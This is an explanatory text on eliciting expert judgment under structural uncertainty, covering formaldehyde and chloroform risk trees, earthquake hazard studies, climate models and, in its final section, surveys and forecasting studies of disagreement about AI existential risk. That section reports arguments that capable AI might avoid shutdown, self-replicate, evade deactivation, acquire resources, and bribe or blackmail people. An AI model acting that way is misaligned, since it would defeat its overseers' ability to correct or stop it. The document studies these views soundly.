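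A leak is stronger evidence than a clean record, because the low-risk school expected so few leaks. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the grain company Archer-Daniels-Midland of letting injected fluid move out of the permitted rock layer at Decatur, Illinois, where the company had found corrosion in a deep monitoring well. Under the panel's definitions, this would be at least a minor leak. If ten comparable projects had been running, the chance of at least one such leak would be about 55% at the panel's median of 1 in 13, but less than 1% at the lower end of its interval.

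One event is weak evidence, and it does not fit the panel's question exactly. The experts had rated leaks from a project's own monitoring wells as unlikely. They had also agreed to assume that operators would complete and seal their wells properly, so this kind of failure should not happen in the projects they were estimating.

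## Rival causal models weighed in one tree for formaldehyde and earthquakes

In the carbon storage study, one wide range hid the disagreement between two schools of thought. Analysts who studied the cancer risk from formaldehyde kept rival hypotheses separate in a probability tree. Each branch is a hypothesis with a probability, and each path through the branches ends in an estimate of the risk. Earthquake engineers use the same method, which they call a logic tree, to estimate how strongly the ground may shake under a nuclear power plant.

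### What the rat experiment left open

Formaldehyde is a common industrial chemical that people breathe in at work and at home. In the early 1980s an experiment for the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology found that it causes nasal cancer in rats. *Expert Scientific Judgment and Cancer Risk Assessment* (Hawkins and Graham, 1988) reports that none of 236 rats developed cancer at 2 parts per million (ppm) in the air, 2 of 235 did at 5.6 ppm, and 103 of 232 did at 14.3 ppm. Between the two highest doses, the concentration rose by a factor of about 2.6 and the cancer rate by a factor of about 50.

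The experiment cannot measure the small risks that regulators care about. Even if the risk at 2 ppm were 1 in 100, there would be a 9% chance of seeing no cancer in 236 rats. Analysts therefore have to extend a curve downward from the high doses, and its shape depends on how the gas causes cancer. If formaldehyde damages DNA directly, a mechanism called genotoxicity, a small dose may carry a proportionally small risk, but if it works by making cells multiply, a dose too low to do that may carry almost none.

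A second dispute was about how much of the gas reaches the DNA. Scientists at the institute exposed rats to radioactive formaldehyde for six hours on two successive days and measured the radioactivity in the DNA from the rats' noses. At low concentrations, they found less than they would have if it were proportional to the concentration in the air. Using the dose that reached the DNA instead of the concentration in the air cut the best estimate of lifetime risk at 1 ppm from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 210,000.

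A panel reviewing the data for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged them premature, and the agency left them out of its 1987 assessment. Hawkins and Graham thought the panel could hardly have agreed on any other verdict, because it was asked whether the data were "good enough". They decided to ask experts how much the data had changed their beliefs.

### Eight experts on one question

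Hawkins and Graham wrote to 339 people who had published papers on related subjects and asked each to nominate up to three experts. About 30% replied. For each expert, they counted at most one nomination per research group. They then worked down the list, skipping people from institutions already represented and people in Europe, whom they could not afford to visit. All eight experts they invited agreed to take part. Hawkins interviewed them in their offices for about three hours each, and the whole study cost less than $25,000.

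Each expert divided probability among three hypotheses about the dose that reaches the DNA. It could be roughly proportional to the dose in the air, or at low concentrations it could be lower (sublinear) or higher (supralinear) than proportional.

| Expert | Sublinear, before the data | Sublinear, after | Proportional, after | Supralinear, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
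| B | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| E | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| F | under 0.25 | under 0.25 | over 0.50 | under 0.25 |
| G | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| H | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The "before" column is somewhat artificial, because the institute had already published its results and the experts had to imagine not knowing them. Hawkins and Graham concluded that opinion was polarized and that four of the eight experts (A, E, G and H) found proportionality implausible. This overstates A's view, since A gave proportionality a probability of 0.30. They recommended that regulators report two estimates of risk, one for each main hypothesis.

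C had no confidence in the experiment and would never have used it to assess risk, so the equal thirds probably reflect ignorance. In a tree, they would count the same as a well-informed even split.

### A tree with four paths

A small tree shows how one expert's weights become a distribution of risk. The first fork is the delivered dose, with A's probabilities of 0.30 for proportional and 0.70 for sublinear. The second fork is the dose-response curve. Starr and Buck, two toxicologists at the institute, had fitted a standard cancer model to the rat data. When the dose falls tenfold, their best estimate of the risk falls a thousandfold, while their 95% upper limit falls almost in proportion to the dose. The tree treats these as two possible curves, one steep and one nearly straight, which simplifies what an upper limit means. Suppose A gives the steep curve a probability of 0.8 and the nearly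 straight one 0.2.

| Delivered dose | Curve | Probability of the path | Lifetime risk at 1 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Steep | 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Proportional | Nearly straight | 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 1 in 560 |
| Sublinear | Steep | 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 1 in 210,000 |
| Sublinear | Nearly straight | 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1 in 1,600 |

Reading down the table from the highest risk, A's distribution gives a 6% chance that the risk is 1 in 560, a 20% chance that it is at least 1 in 1,600, and a 44% chance that it is at least 1 in 4,000. The median is 1 in 210,000. The mean, which weights each risk by its probability, is about 1 in 3,900, more than 50 times the median.

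The tree also shows how much the experts' disagreements affect the result. The eight experts were polarized over whether the delivered dose is sublinear or proportional, but the answer changes the mean only about fourfold. With the same weights on the curves, an expert who is certain that the dose is sublinear gets a mean of 1 in 7,800, and one who is certain that it is proportional gets 1 in 1,800.

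At 0.1 ppm the choice of curve matters even more. The two steep paths, with a combined probability of 0.8, give risks of 1 in 4 million or less. The two nearly straight paths give 1 in 16,000 or more and supply almost all of the mean, which is 1 in 55,000. No path predicts a risk near that mean. A regulator would learn more from hearing that the risk is probably negligible, but has a one in five chance of being thousands of times higher, than from hearing the mean.

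### The full formaldehyde tree

Evans, Graham and colleagues (1994), in *A Distributional Approach to Characterizing Low‐Dose Cancer Risk*, applied a larger tree to formaldehyde in homes and workplaces and compared the resulting distributions with the single figures federal agencies had reported. Small (2008), in *Methods for Assessing Uncertainty in Fundamental Assumptions and Associated Models*, rebuilt an early version of this tree using weights that two analysts, Holland and Sielken, had assigned around 1990.

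| Fork | Alternatives and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Does it cause cancer in people? | Yes 0.8; no 0.2 |
| How does it cause cancer? | Cell growth only 0.8; cell growth and DNA damage 0.195; DNA damage only 0.005 |
| Which dose counts? | Amount bound to DNA 0.6; total daily intake 0.3; concentration in the air 0.1 |
| Which dose-response curve? | Four curves, with weights that depend on the mechanism and the dose measure |
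| Which rat tumors count? | Malignant only 0.8; malignant and benign 0.2 |
| How do rats compare with people? | Three rules, with weights that depend on the dose measure |

These choices give 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 432 paths. The analyst has to fit a curve and calculate a risk for each one. Software then multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds up the results for paths that end in similar risks.

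The weight on each dose-response curve depends on the assumed biology. If formaldehyde only makes cells grow and the dose that counts is the amount bound to DNA, a threshold-like curve has a probability of 0.2 and a curve that is linear at every dose has a probability of zero. If the mechanism is DNA damage alone, with the same dose measure, the linear curve has a probability of 0.75. Its probability over the whole tree is only 0.3%, because Holland and Sielken thought DNA damage alone was so unlikely. The paths that give the highest risks therefore depend on a weight of 0.005 chosen by these two people.

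Small calculated the lifetime risk for someone who breathes 1 part per billion of formaldehyde for 30 hours a week from the age of four. With the best estimate on every path, 83% of the probability falls on a risk of effectively zero, and the rest is spread from 1 in a trillion to 1 in 1,000. With the 95% upper limit on every path, only 41% falls on zero. The mean risk is about 2 in a million with the best estimates and 4 in a million with the upper limits, and a few high-risk paths dominate both means.

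The tree can also show how new research would change the probabilities. If scientists learned that formaldehyde does cause cancer in people and that doses should be converted from rats to people using body weight to the power of two-thirds, the probability that the best estimate exceeds one in a million would rise from 6.6% to 18%. The second finding would also change probabilities earlier in the tree. Holland and Sielken had linked that conversion rule mostly to the other two dose measures, so the probability that the amount bound to DNA is the right measure would fall from 0.6 to about 0.34.

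Small stresses that this is a demonstration and not an assessment of formaldehyde, partly because the tree omits some processes that scientists think matter. He advises readers to look only at orders of magnitude. *Quantifying Uncertainty in a Risk Assessment Using Human Data* starts its tree from studies of people exposed to formaldehyde. This avoids the conversion from rats but adds uncertainty about how much formaldehyde those people were exposed to in the past.

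### One tree, several distributions for chloroform

Holland and Sielken supplied a single set of weights. Evans et al. (1994), in *Use of Probabilistic Expert Judgment in Uncertainty Analysis of Carcinogenic Potency*, had several experts weight the same tree for chloroform in drinking water. Specialists in science policy chose experts in cancer biology, in how the body processes chemicals and in dose-response modeling. At a workshop, the experts reviewed the data, practiced giving probabilities and agreed on one tree based on biological theories of cancer.

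The experts disagreed about the risk. At 100 parts per billion, some experts' distributions gave practically no risk, while others put some probability on risks large enough to regulate. The estimates were also much lower when calculated from liver tumors in animals than from kidney tumors.

An agreed tree is therefore a shared list of hypotheses, which the experts can weigh very differently. It still improves on the separate geoengineering maps, because analysts can trace the disagreement to particular forks. Morgan, who objects to merging the judgments of experts with different underlying models, cites this work as a way to handle such models. Each expert weighs every model, so the resulting distribution at least represents one person's view.

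### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

In the 1980s two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear power plant sites in the central and eastern United States. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) worked for the electricity companies. Large earthquakes are rare in the region, so both groups relied on experts to judge where earthquakes could start, how often they would occur and how strongly the ground would shake at a given distance. The formula used to estimate the shaking is called a ground-motion model.

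The two studies had similar median hazards at many sites, but Livermore's mean hazard was much higher. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts favored a model that predicted far stronger shaking than the others' models did, and EPRI used no comparable model. Livermore's results changed greatly when this expert was left out.

One expert can largely determine the mean. In an invented example, four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert supplies 96% of it. Without that expert, the mean falls by a factor of about 21. A design standard based on the mean therefore depends mostly on whether one believes the fifth expert.

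Dropping the outlier would have been a poor remedy, for the reasons Morgan gives against pooling. Livermore went back to its experts in the early 1990s and got lower means, closer to EPRI's. A committee led by Robert Budnitz and sponsored by the regulator, the Department of Energy and EPRI concluded that such studies had differed mainly because of their procedures and less because of the science.

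### Evaluators and an integrator

The committee's remedy was to separate roles that a single expert usually combines. CCSP's 2008 guidance quotes the committee's account. Proponents come to the meetings to defend a particular model and debate it with the panel. The panel members act as "informed evaluators of a range of viewpoints", whatever model they use in their own research, and advise on how to represent the view of the scientific community as a whole.

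A technical facilitator/integrator interviews the experts one by one, leads the group discussions and combines the data, models and interpretations into a full distribution of the hazard at the site. This person and the evaluators "own" the study and have to defend it. At Livermore, by contrast, the fifth expert's model entered the mean, and no one was responsible for asking how much support it had among other seismologists.

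The guidance calls this process very time-consuming and expensive, because it takes weeks or more of each expert's time. The formaldehyde experts, by comparison, spent between half a day and three days preparing, in addition to the interview. Because of these demands, the committee defined four levels of effort and kept the full process for the most contested and important questions. Swiss nuclear operators used the highest level for their plants in the early 2000s. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked for one of those plants, argued that the way the procedure combined opinions exaggerated the uncertainty and therefore the hazard. His employer had an interest in a lower estimate, but the mean hazard estimate does rise when evaluators spread their weights widely over models that predict strong shaking.

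The integrator's power is also hard to check. Two integrators could hear the same debate and assign the extreme model weights of 0.02 and 0.10. In the invented example, those weights give means of about 1 in 34,000 and 1 in 9,200. Because the integrator owns the weight, critics know whom to question, but that doesn't show them which weight is right.

### Switching between structures

A third option is to show the result under each structure without giving the structures any probabilities. Small describes a 1994 analysis of benzene, another carcinogen, in which the statistician Kenny Crump ran 96 combinations of assumptions and reported the range of results. EPA's range had the same upper end, but its lower end was 80 times higher than Crump's. Neither Crump nor EPA gave probabilities within the range.

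Morgan and Hadi Dowlatabadi built this option into a climate policy model called ICAM, which divides the world into twelve regions and runs from 1975 to 2100 in five-year steps. Users navigate the model through nested influence diagrams. They can switch some of its causal assumptions, including whether companies will find new oil and gas deposits and whether higher fuel prices speed up technical progress.

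The team's probability that a particular carbon tax would bring net benefits to the world ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, depending on the model's structure. Each figure already included uncertainty about the numbers in the model, so an analyst who used only one structure could have reported a confident answer either way.

A later comparison varied only the energy and emissions parts of the model, using nine combinations of answers to four yes-or-no questions. The average cost of cutting emissions ranged from 0.05% to 0.48% of welfare. Two combinations that differed on three of the four questions both gave 0.23%. Without any policy, the world emitted 40 billion tonnes of carbon a year in 2100 under one and 73 billion under the other. Experts who agreed on the cost could therefore have made quite different assumptions about energy and emissions.

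Morgan doubts that searching for a single best policy makes sense under such uncertainty. His team instead looked for a strategy that did well across many model structures. They simulated decision-makers who observe the climate, choose a strategy and revise it every few years. Controlling the concentration of greenhouse gases did better than controlling emissions or temperature. Such a result is useful to people who cannot agree on the structure, though Morgan says many problems will not have a strategy that works across all of them.

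### Building the branches with a group

All these methods depend on someone drawing up the list of structures, and analysts often do this alone. Burgman, Layman and French (2021), in *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, argue that this stage needs the precautions researchers already take when they ask experts for numbers. They cite an experiment in which thirteen research groups received the same data on fallout from the Chernobyl accident and estimated how much radioactive cesium people had in their bodies. One group overestimated the amount in people's diets and wrongly assumed that farmers would plow the soil. Its predictions were too high for 1987 and too low for 1989.

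A group may also know about a cause that the analyst has missed. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, British modelers did not include agency staff who worked in several care homes and could carry the virus between them. One modeler later said that many people could have told them about this if asked.

There are roughly two kinds of methods. In the first, people draw causal diagrams and then merge them. Cawson and colleagues asked groups of specialists what drives fire in the wet forests of eastern Australia. One group built its diagram around moisture and another around microclimate. The researchers then combined thirteen diagrams, keeping the factors and arrows that occurred most often. In the merged diagram, nearly every factor was connected to every other. Burgman and colleagues point out that such a diagram is hard to test, because the testable claims in a causal diagram come from the arrows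 left out of it.

Asking people about every pair of factors is more thorough but tiring. With 22 concepts, the geoengineering study would have needed 462 questions, one for each direction of each pair.

In the second family, people build separate models and compare them before combining anything. Shea and colleagues proposed that each team build its own model and make predictions, discuss the differences in a structured meeting, and then revise its model independently. Nicholson and colleagues developed a similar process for Bayesian networks, which are influence diagrams with a probability table for each node. Participants, who remain anonymous, first draw diagrams alone, then agree on the nodes and arrows, fill in the probabilities and write a joint report. Burgman and colleagues do not recommend any one procedure as best practice, because there are too few well-documented cases to compare.

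### What a tree needs from its branches and its experts

The branches at a fork must exclude one another, or the tree will count some possibilities twice. But formaldehyde could cause cancer by both damaging DNA and making cells grow, so Holland and Sielken added a branch for both mechanisms together, which received 39 times the weight of DNA damage alone. This approach gets unwieldy with more mechanisms, since three that can act together need seven branches and five need 31.

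The branches must also cover every possibility. B and D gave the supralinear hypothesis probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, but Starr and Buck had calculated no risk for it, so the four-path tree leaves out this part of B's and D's beliefs. Small's tree calculates risk from nasal tumors in rats. By 2011, EPA was also estimating the risk of leukemia and Hodgkin lymphoma, and the National Academies' *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's Draft IRIS Assessment of Formaldehyde* (2011) described the mechanism for both as still questionable. A tree based on the rat tumors would have left out that dispute.

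Analysts can add a branch for "something else", but nobody can calculate its risk. Suppose A gives such a branch a probability of 0.05 and scales down the other probabilities so that the total stays at 1. If the new branch's risk were zero, the mean at 1 ppm would hardly change. If it were 1 in 100, the mean would almost triple, to about 1 in 1,350. Morgan recommends setting bounds on the outcome when analysts cannot list all the models, though he expects experts to identify only some of the surprises and to give probabilities for only some of those.

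Finally, the experts have to give some probability to models they reject. Small considers a study of formaldehyde's mechanism that gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it pointed to DNA damage alone, Holland and Sielken's probability for that mechanism would rise from 0.005 to about 0.04. An expert who had started from zero would stay at zero after any number of such studies. Likewise, H gave the sublinear hypothesis a probability of 1, so no measurement of the delivered dose, however accurate, could change H's answer.

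The earthquake procedure offers a way around this, because an evaluator can reject a model and still report that many competent colleagues accept it. H could have given proportionality some weight this way, since B, D and F all thought it the most likely hypothesis. But the answer would then describe opinion among toxicologists rather than the probability that the delivered dose is proportional.

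## How far experts disagree about AI risk, and about what

Published estimates of p(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, range from 0% to almost 100%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at 0%, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, at almost 100%. The paper takes its figures from a list on the website of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems.

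The people on a list of well-known names did not answer the same question at the same time. For LeCun, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites a post that gives a probability below 1%. Such a list also can't show how many researchers hold each view, which takes a survey.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts runs the largest surveys, polling researchers who have published at major AI conferences. In its 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. A poll that asks only which outcome is more likely will therefore miss the worry that many optimists have.

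Small changes in wording made a large difference to the forecasts. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defined full automation of labor as the point when machines could be built to do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These are close to the same event, since an occupation consists of tasks. Yet respondents gave the first a 50% chance of happening by 2047, and the second a 50% chance only by 2116.

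Field wanted to know why researchers disagree. He emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of the statements show where the groups differed:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
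|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

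If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% of them agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. The 77% is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than it looks. Every average in the column for safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths, which suggests that the column covers only seven people, most of whom came from the fellowship program that funded the study.

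The response rate was 10%, so answers from the people who did not respond could change any of these results. If they agreed with the last statement half as often as respondents did, the share of everyone invited who agreed would be about 42%.

### Two groups chosen because they disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has tried to find the reasons behind people's estimates. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 were experts in subjects related to existential risk. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

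The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The two groups were little closer after months of argument. Critics replied that few of the experts could make the case for AI risk well, and that participants had spent too little time on it.

The Institute followed up with a smaller, more intensive study. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that brought together 22 people in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organizers expected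 to give more than 10%. The organizers began their search for this group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the study.

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Participants debated on an online forum and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which a skeptic and a concerned participant had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

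The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six participants in the concerned group lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI after the recent release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one moved some probability to an AI takeover that falls short of existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason.

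Forecasts varied widely around the medians. At the start, the skeptics' forecasts ranged from one in a billion to 3%, and the concerned group's from 4% to 65%. Nobody in the study held the view of Yampolskiy or Yudkowsky, and the recruitment rules left out most people whose estimates fall between 1% and 10%. The study can therefore show why two particular camps disagree, but not how many experts belong to each.

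The size of the gap depends heavily on the outcome in question:

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 (final forecast) | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction by 2100 | 12% | 0.02% |
| People use AI to cause extinction by 2100 | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
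| Misuse of AI causes a large fall in human well-being by 2100 | 2% | 4% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| At least one of several bad outcomes within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the skeptics' in the first row, but the two nearly agree in the last row. The skeptics are more pessimistic than the concerned group about the misuse of AI to make life much worse.

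### The two positions

In a survey at the end of the project, each side wrote down its own best arguments and then the other side's.

The skeptics argued that extinction by 2100 would require many separate things to go wrong in a short time, and that many of them are unlikely. They thought killing everyone would be very hard, because people live in remote places and would fight back. They also argued that few of the many goals an AI could have require the death of all humans. One skeptic pointed out that people dislike cockroaches but nobody tries to kill every one. Deception and violence also take effort and expose an AI to retaliation, so it may have easier ways to get what it wants. The skeptics also expected training on human data to give an AI something like human values.

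Skeptics also expected delays. A system may match people at most mental work long before it can run machines in the physical world, and some tasks may need people for much longer, as self-driving cars have shown. Companies take time to adopt new technology, and governments could restrict it. Several skeptics accepted that AI will eventually have enormous power, but they didn't expect this by 2100.

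The concerned participants reversed the first argument, saying that many things must go right for humanity to survive. They argued that alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, looks difficult, that years of work by capable people have made limited progress on it, and that competition rewards companies that move fast. They also relied on instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a system might remove people as a threat, or use up what they need to live on, without hating them. One participant argued that somebody will eventually build a system with an open-ended goal, and that a system that is safe because its abilities are limited could not stop it.

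This account doesn't require robots, since an AI could bribe or blackmail people or act through computers. The concerned group thought historical rates were of little use for judging something so new. If a precedent was needed, they would choose the arrival of humans, which drove large mammals to extinction on most continents.

Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each side could summarize the other well, and concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the dispute. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the first claim on the concerned group's list, that survival needs many things to go right. The omission matters because this claim can greatly raise the estimated probability of extinction. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with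 an even chance, its probability is about 3%, but if survival requires five independent successes with the same odds, the probability of extinction is about 97%.

### What would change their minds

The researchers asked the participants for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Together they came up with about 250, and the participants made forecasts on the most promising 33 or so. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what the forecast of catastrophe should be if the event did not happen.

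In the report's example, Alice gives a 20% chance of catastrophe. She thinks there is a 35% chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if that happened. Her current estimate must equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Her estimate must therefore fall to about 15.7% if no AI does this by 2030 (0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20).

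By the same rule, a skeptic with a very low forecast must think it unlikely that anything will raise it much. Someone who forecasts 0.1% and would move to 1% after some event can give that event a probability of at most 10%. Otherwise, the probability-weighted average of their possible later forecasts would be above 0.1%.

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their estimate of the risk of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%, if it happened. The median concerned participant thought it 25% likely. For the typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their risk estimates by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage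 points to 21.5.

Other questions would change only one side's estimates. If researchers found a solution to alignment that most careful observers accepted in principle, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would not change. Both groups put the chance of such a solution at 5%.

Each group's most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The skeptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction at 5% or more. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates. The participants may have reasoned that people they respect would change their minds only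 for good reason. But answers to such questions show whom someone trusts and little about what they think causes the harm.

Some of the answers were also unstable. The researchers asked the METR question twice in slightly different words, first as a ten-minute forecast and later as an hour-long one, and the concerned group's median fell from 40% to 25%. They did the same with a question about two events in which AIs kill large and growing numbers of people. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said these events would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37%, but after an hour, said they would lower it to 17%. Some may have decided on reflection that such disasters would force governments to act, but with 11 people in a group, two or three changed answers could also move a median that far.

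### Parameter, structural or value disagreement

The date at which AI overtakes humanity looks like a parameter disagreement. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work this century. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force that decides the future in 2045. The median skeptic expected this in 2450, though three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". The groups also disagreed about when the risk is highest. The concerned group put 35% on at least one bad outcome before 2100 and 4% on the following nine centuries, while the skeptics put 7.6% on the first period and 32% on the second.

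These figures make the dispute look smaller than it is. The bad outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being. The skeptics gave almost no probability to extinction before 2100, so nearly all of their 7.6% must come from the other outcomes, while the concerned group was thinking largely of extinction. Two experts can agree on a total while disagreeing about what makes it up, as in the climate example, where two experts were both certain but believed in opposite causes.

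Whether a capable AI will develop goals of its own is a structural question, because the answer determines whether a diagram has an arrow from capability to dangerous behavior. Skeptics accepted that such goals are possible but saw no reason to think them more likely than any others, while the concerned group thought instrumental convergence makes them likely. Field's respondents divided along similar lines. Those who thought future AIs will be tools also tended to think that we can turn them off and that the risks are overstated, while those who expected drives for self-preservation tended to think researchers should be concerned. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views of AI.

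Field's evidence falls short of showing that experts form two separate camps. Some links in his network of beliefs have correlations as low as 0.25, so one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. On average, the safety researchers differed least from the rest on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, and much more on whether people could switch the system off. For most respondents, then, the disputed arrow may be the one from human control to harm.

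Economic growth is the clearest case in which experts disagree about whether something would raise or lower the risk. Participants in the 2023 study estimated the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the skeptics, and every skeptic's forecast was below the lowest one from the concerned group. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight said that it would lower it, and four said neither. Some thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI, and others thought it would show that such AI was close to being dangerous. The answers did not divide by camp, so a camp's average would hide the disagreement within it.

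But these answers can't be copied onto the arrows of a causal diagram. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants treated an event as a sign of the kind of world they were in, without considering what the event would cause. For example, a new safety law might reduce the risk but still be bad news if governments would pass it only after something alarming had happened.

There is less evidence that experts disagree about values. Many skeptics considered their own low forecasts worryingly high. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. For these people, the gap in probabilities has little bearing on what to do. But some participants did not think it would necessarily be bad if AI displaced humans as the main force in the world, so counting this as harm in a diagram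 favors one side of the disagreement.

Field asked when we should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that does research in science and engineering better than the best human scientists. Safety researchers mostly answered "eventually, but not soon", and industry respondents were more divided. We can't tell from the answers how much of the disagreement comes from values and how much from beliefs, because people who wanted AGI sooner also tended to believe they could switch it off. Someone might want it soon because they value its benefits or because they think the danger is small.

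Respondents also differed over which harms belong in the diagram. In answer to Field's open questions, one respondent named companies that use AI unethically as the pressing danger, and another named slow damage through disinformation, inequality and autonomous weapons. An expert with either view might give extinction a tiny probability and still be very worried about AI.

One part of the dispute fits none of the three kinds. The concerned group was more willing to trust an argument with several steps and no direct test, while the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They disagree about what counts as evidence, and this affects every probability in the diagram. Some readers of the Institute's summary asked whether the concerned group trusts long arguments in general or only about AI, and the Institute lists this among the questions it would like to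 study. Another reader suggested that anybody who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, whether or not they usually trust long arguments.

### Does unfamiliarity explain the skeptics?

Field suggests that much skepticism comes from ignorance of AI safety research. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. In his abstract, Field says that only 21% had heard of it, but in his results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

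But people who are already worried are more likely to read the safety literature, so their worry may explain their reading rather than the other way around. Two experiments tested this more directly. Field gave each respondent one of four texts at random, three of which warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and found no significant change in their views. Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each text, so he could have missed a modest effect. The Institute's skeptics read a long series of essays on AI risk, questioned specialists and spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and their median estimate of the risk rose by 0.02 percentage points. The organizers had picked them from people who stayed skeptical through the first tournament, so they were hard to persuade. Still, if ignorance explained most of the gap, the gap should have narrowed more than that.

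### Whether anyone has the skill to predict this

Granger Morgan cautions that people who know a subject well may still be unable to forecast it, especially where human behavior decides the outcome. This applies directly to AI risk, because an expert who estimates p(doom) has to guess what companies, voters and governments will do over most of a century, whereas a scientist who estimates climate sensitivity is estimating a property of the planet.

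The participants' forecasts depend heavily on what governments do. The median concerned participant would raise their forecast from 25% to 40% if major powers went to war for a year, and lower it to 9% if governments enforced an international pause in AI development for six months. Three participants lowered their forecasts because politicians had begun to take notice. A forecast can also affect its own outcome, because a warning that frightens governments into acting makes the disaster less likely.

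Most evidence that people can forecast well comes from politics and short periods. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other people, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Philip Tetlock, who worked on the 2023 study, and his colleagues have found that experts can beat a simple extrapolation over 25 years on some questions, but much less accurately than over two years. Nobody has measured skill over 77 years. One skeptic in the study cited Tetlock's earlier view that such long-term forecasts are very unreliable.

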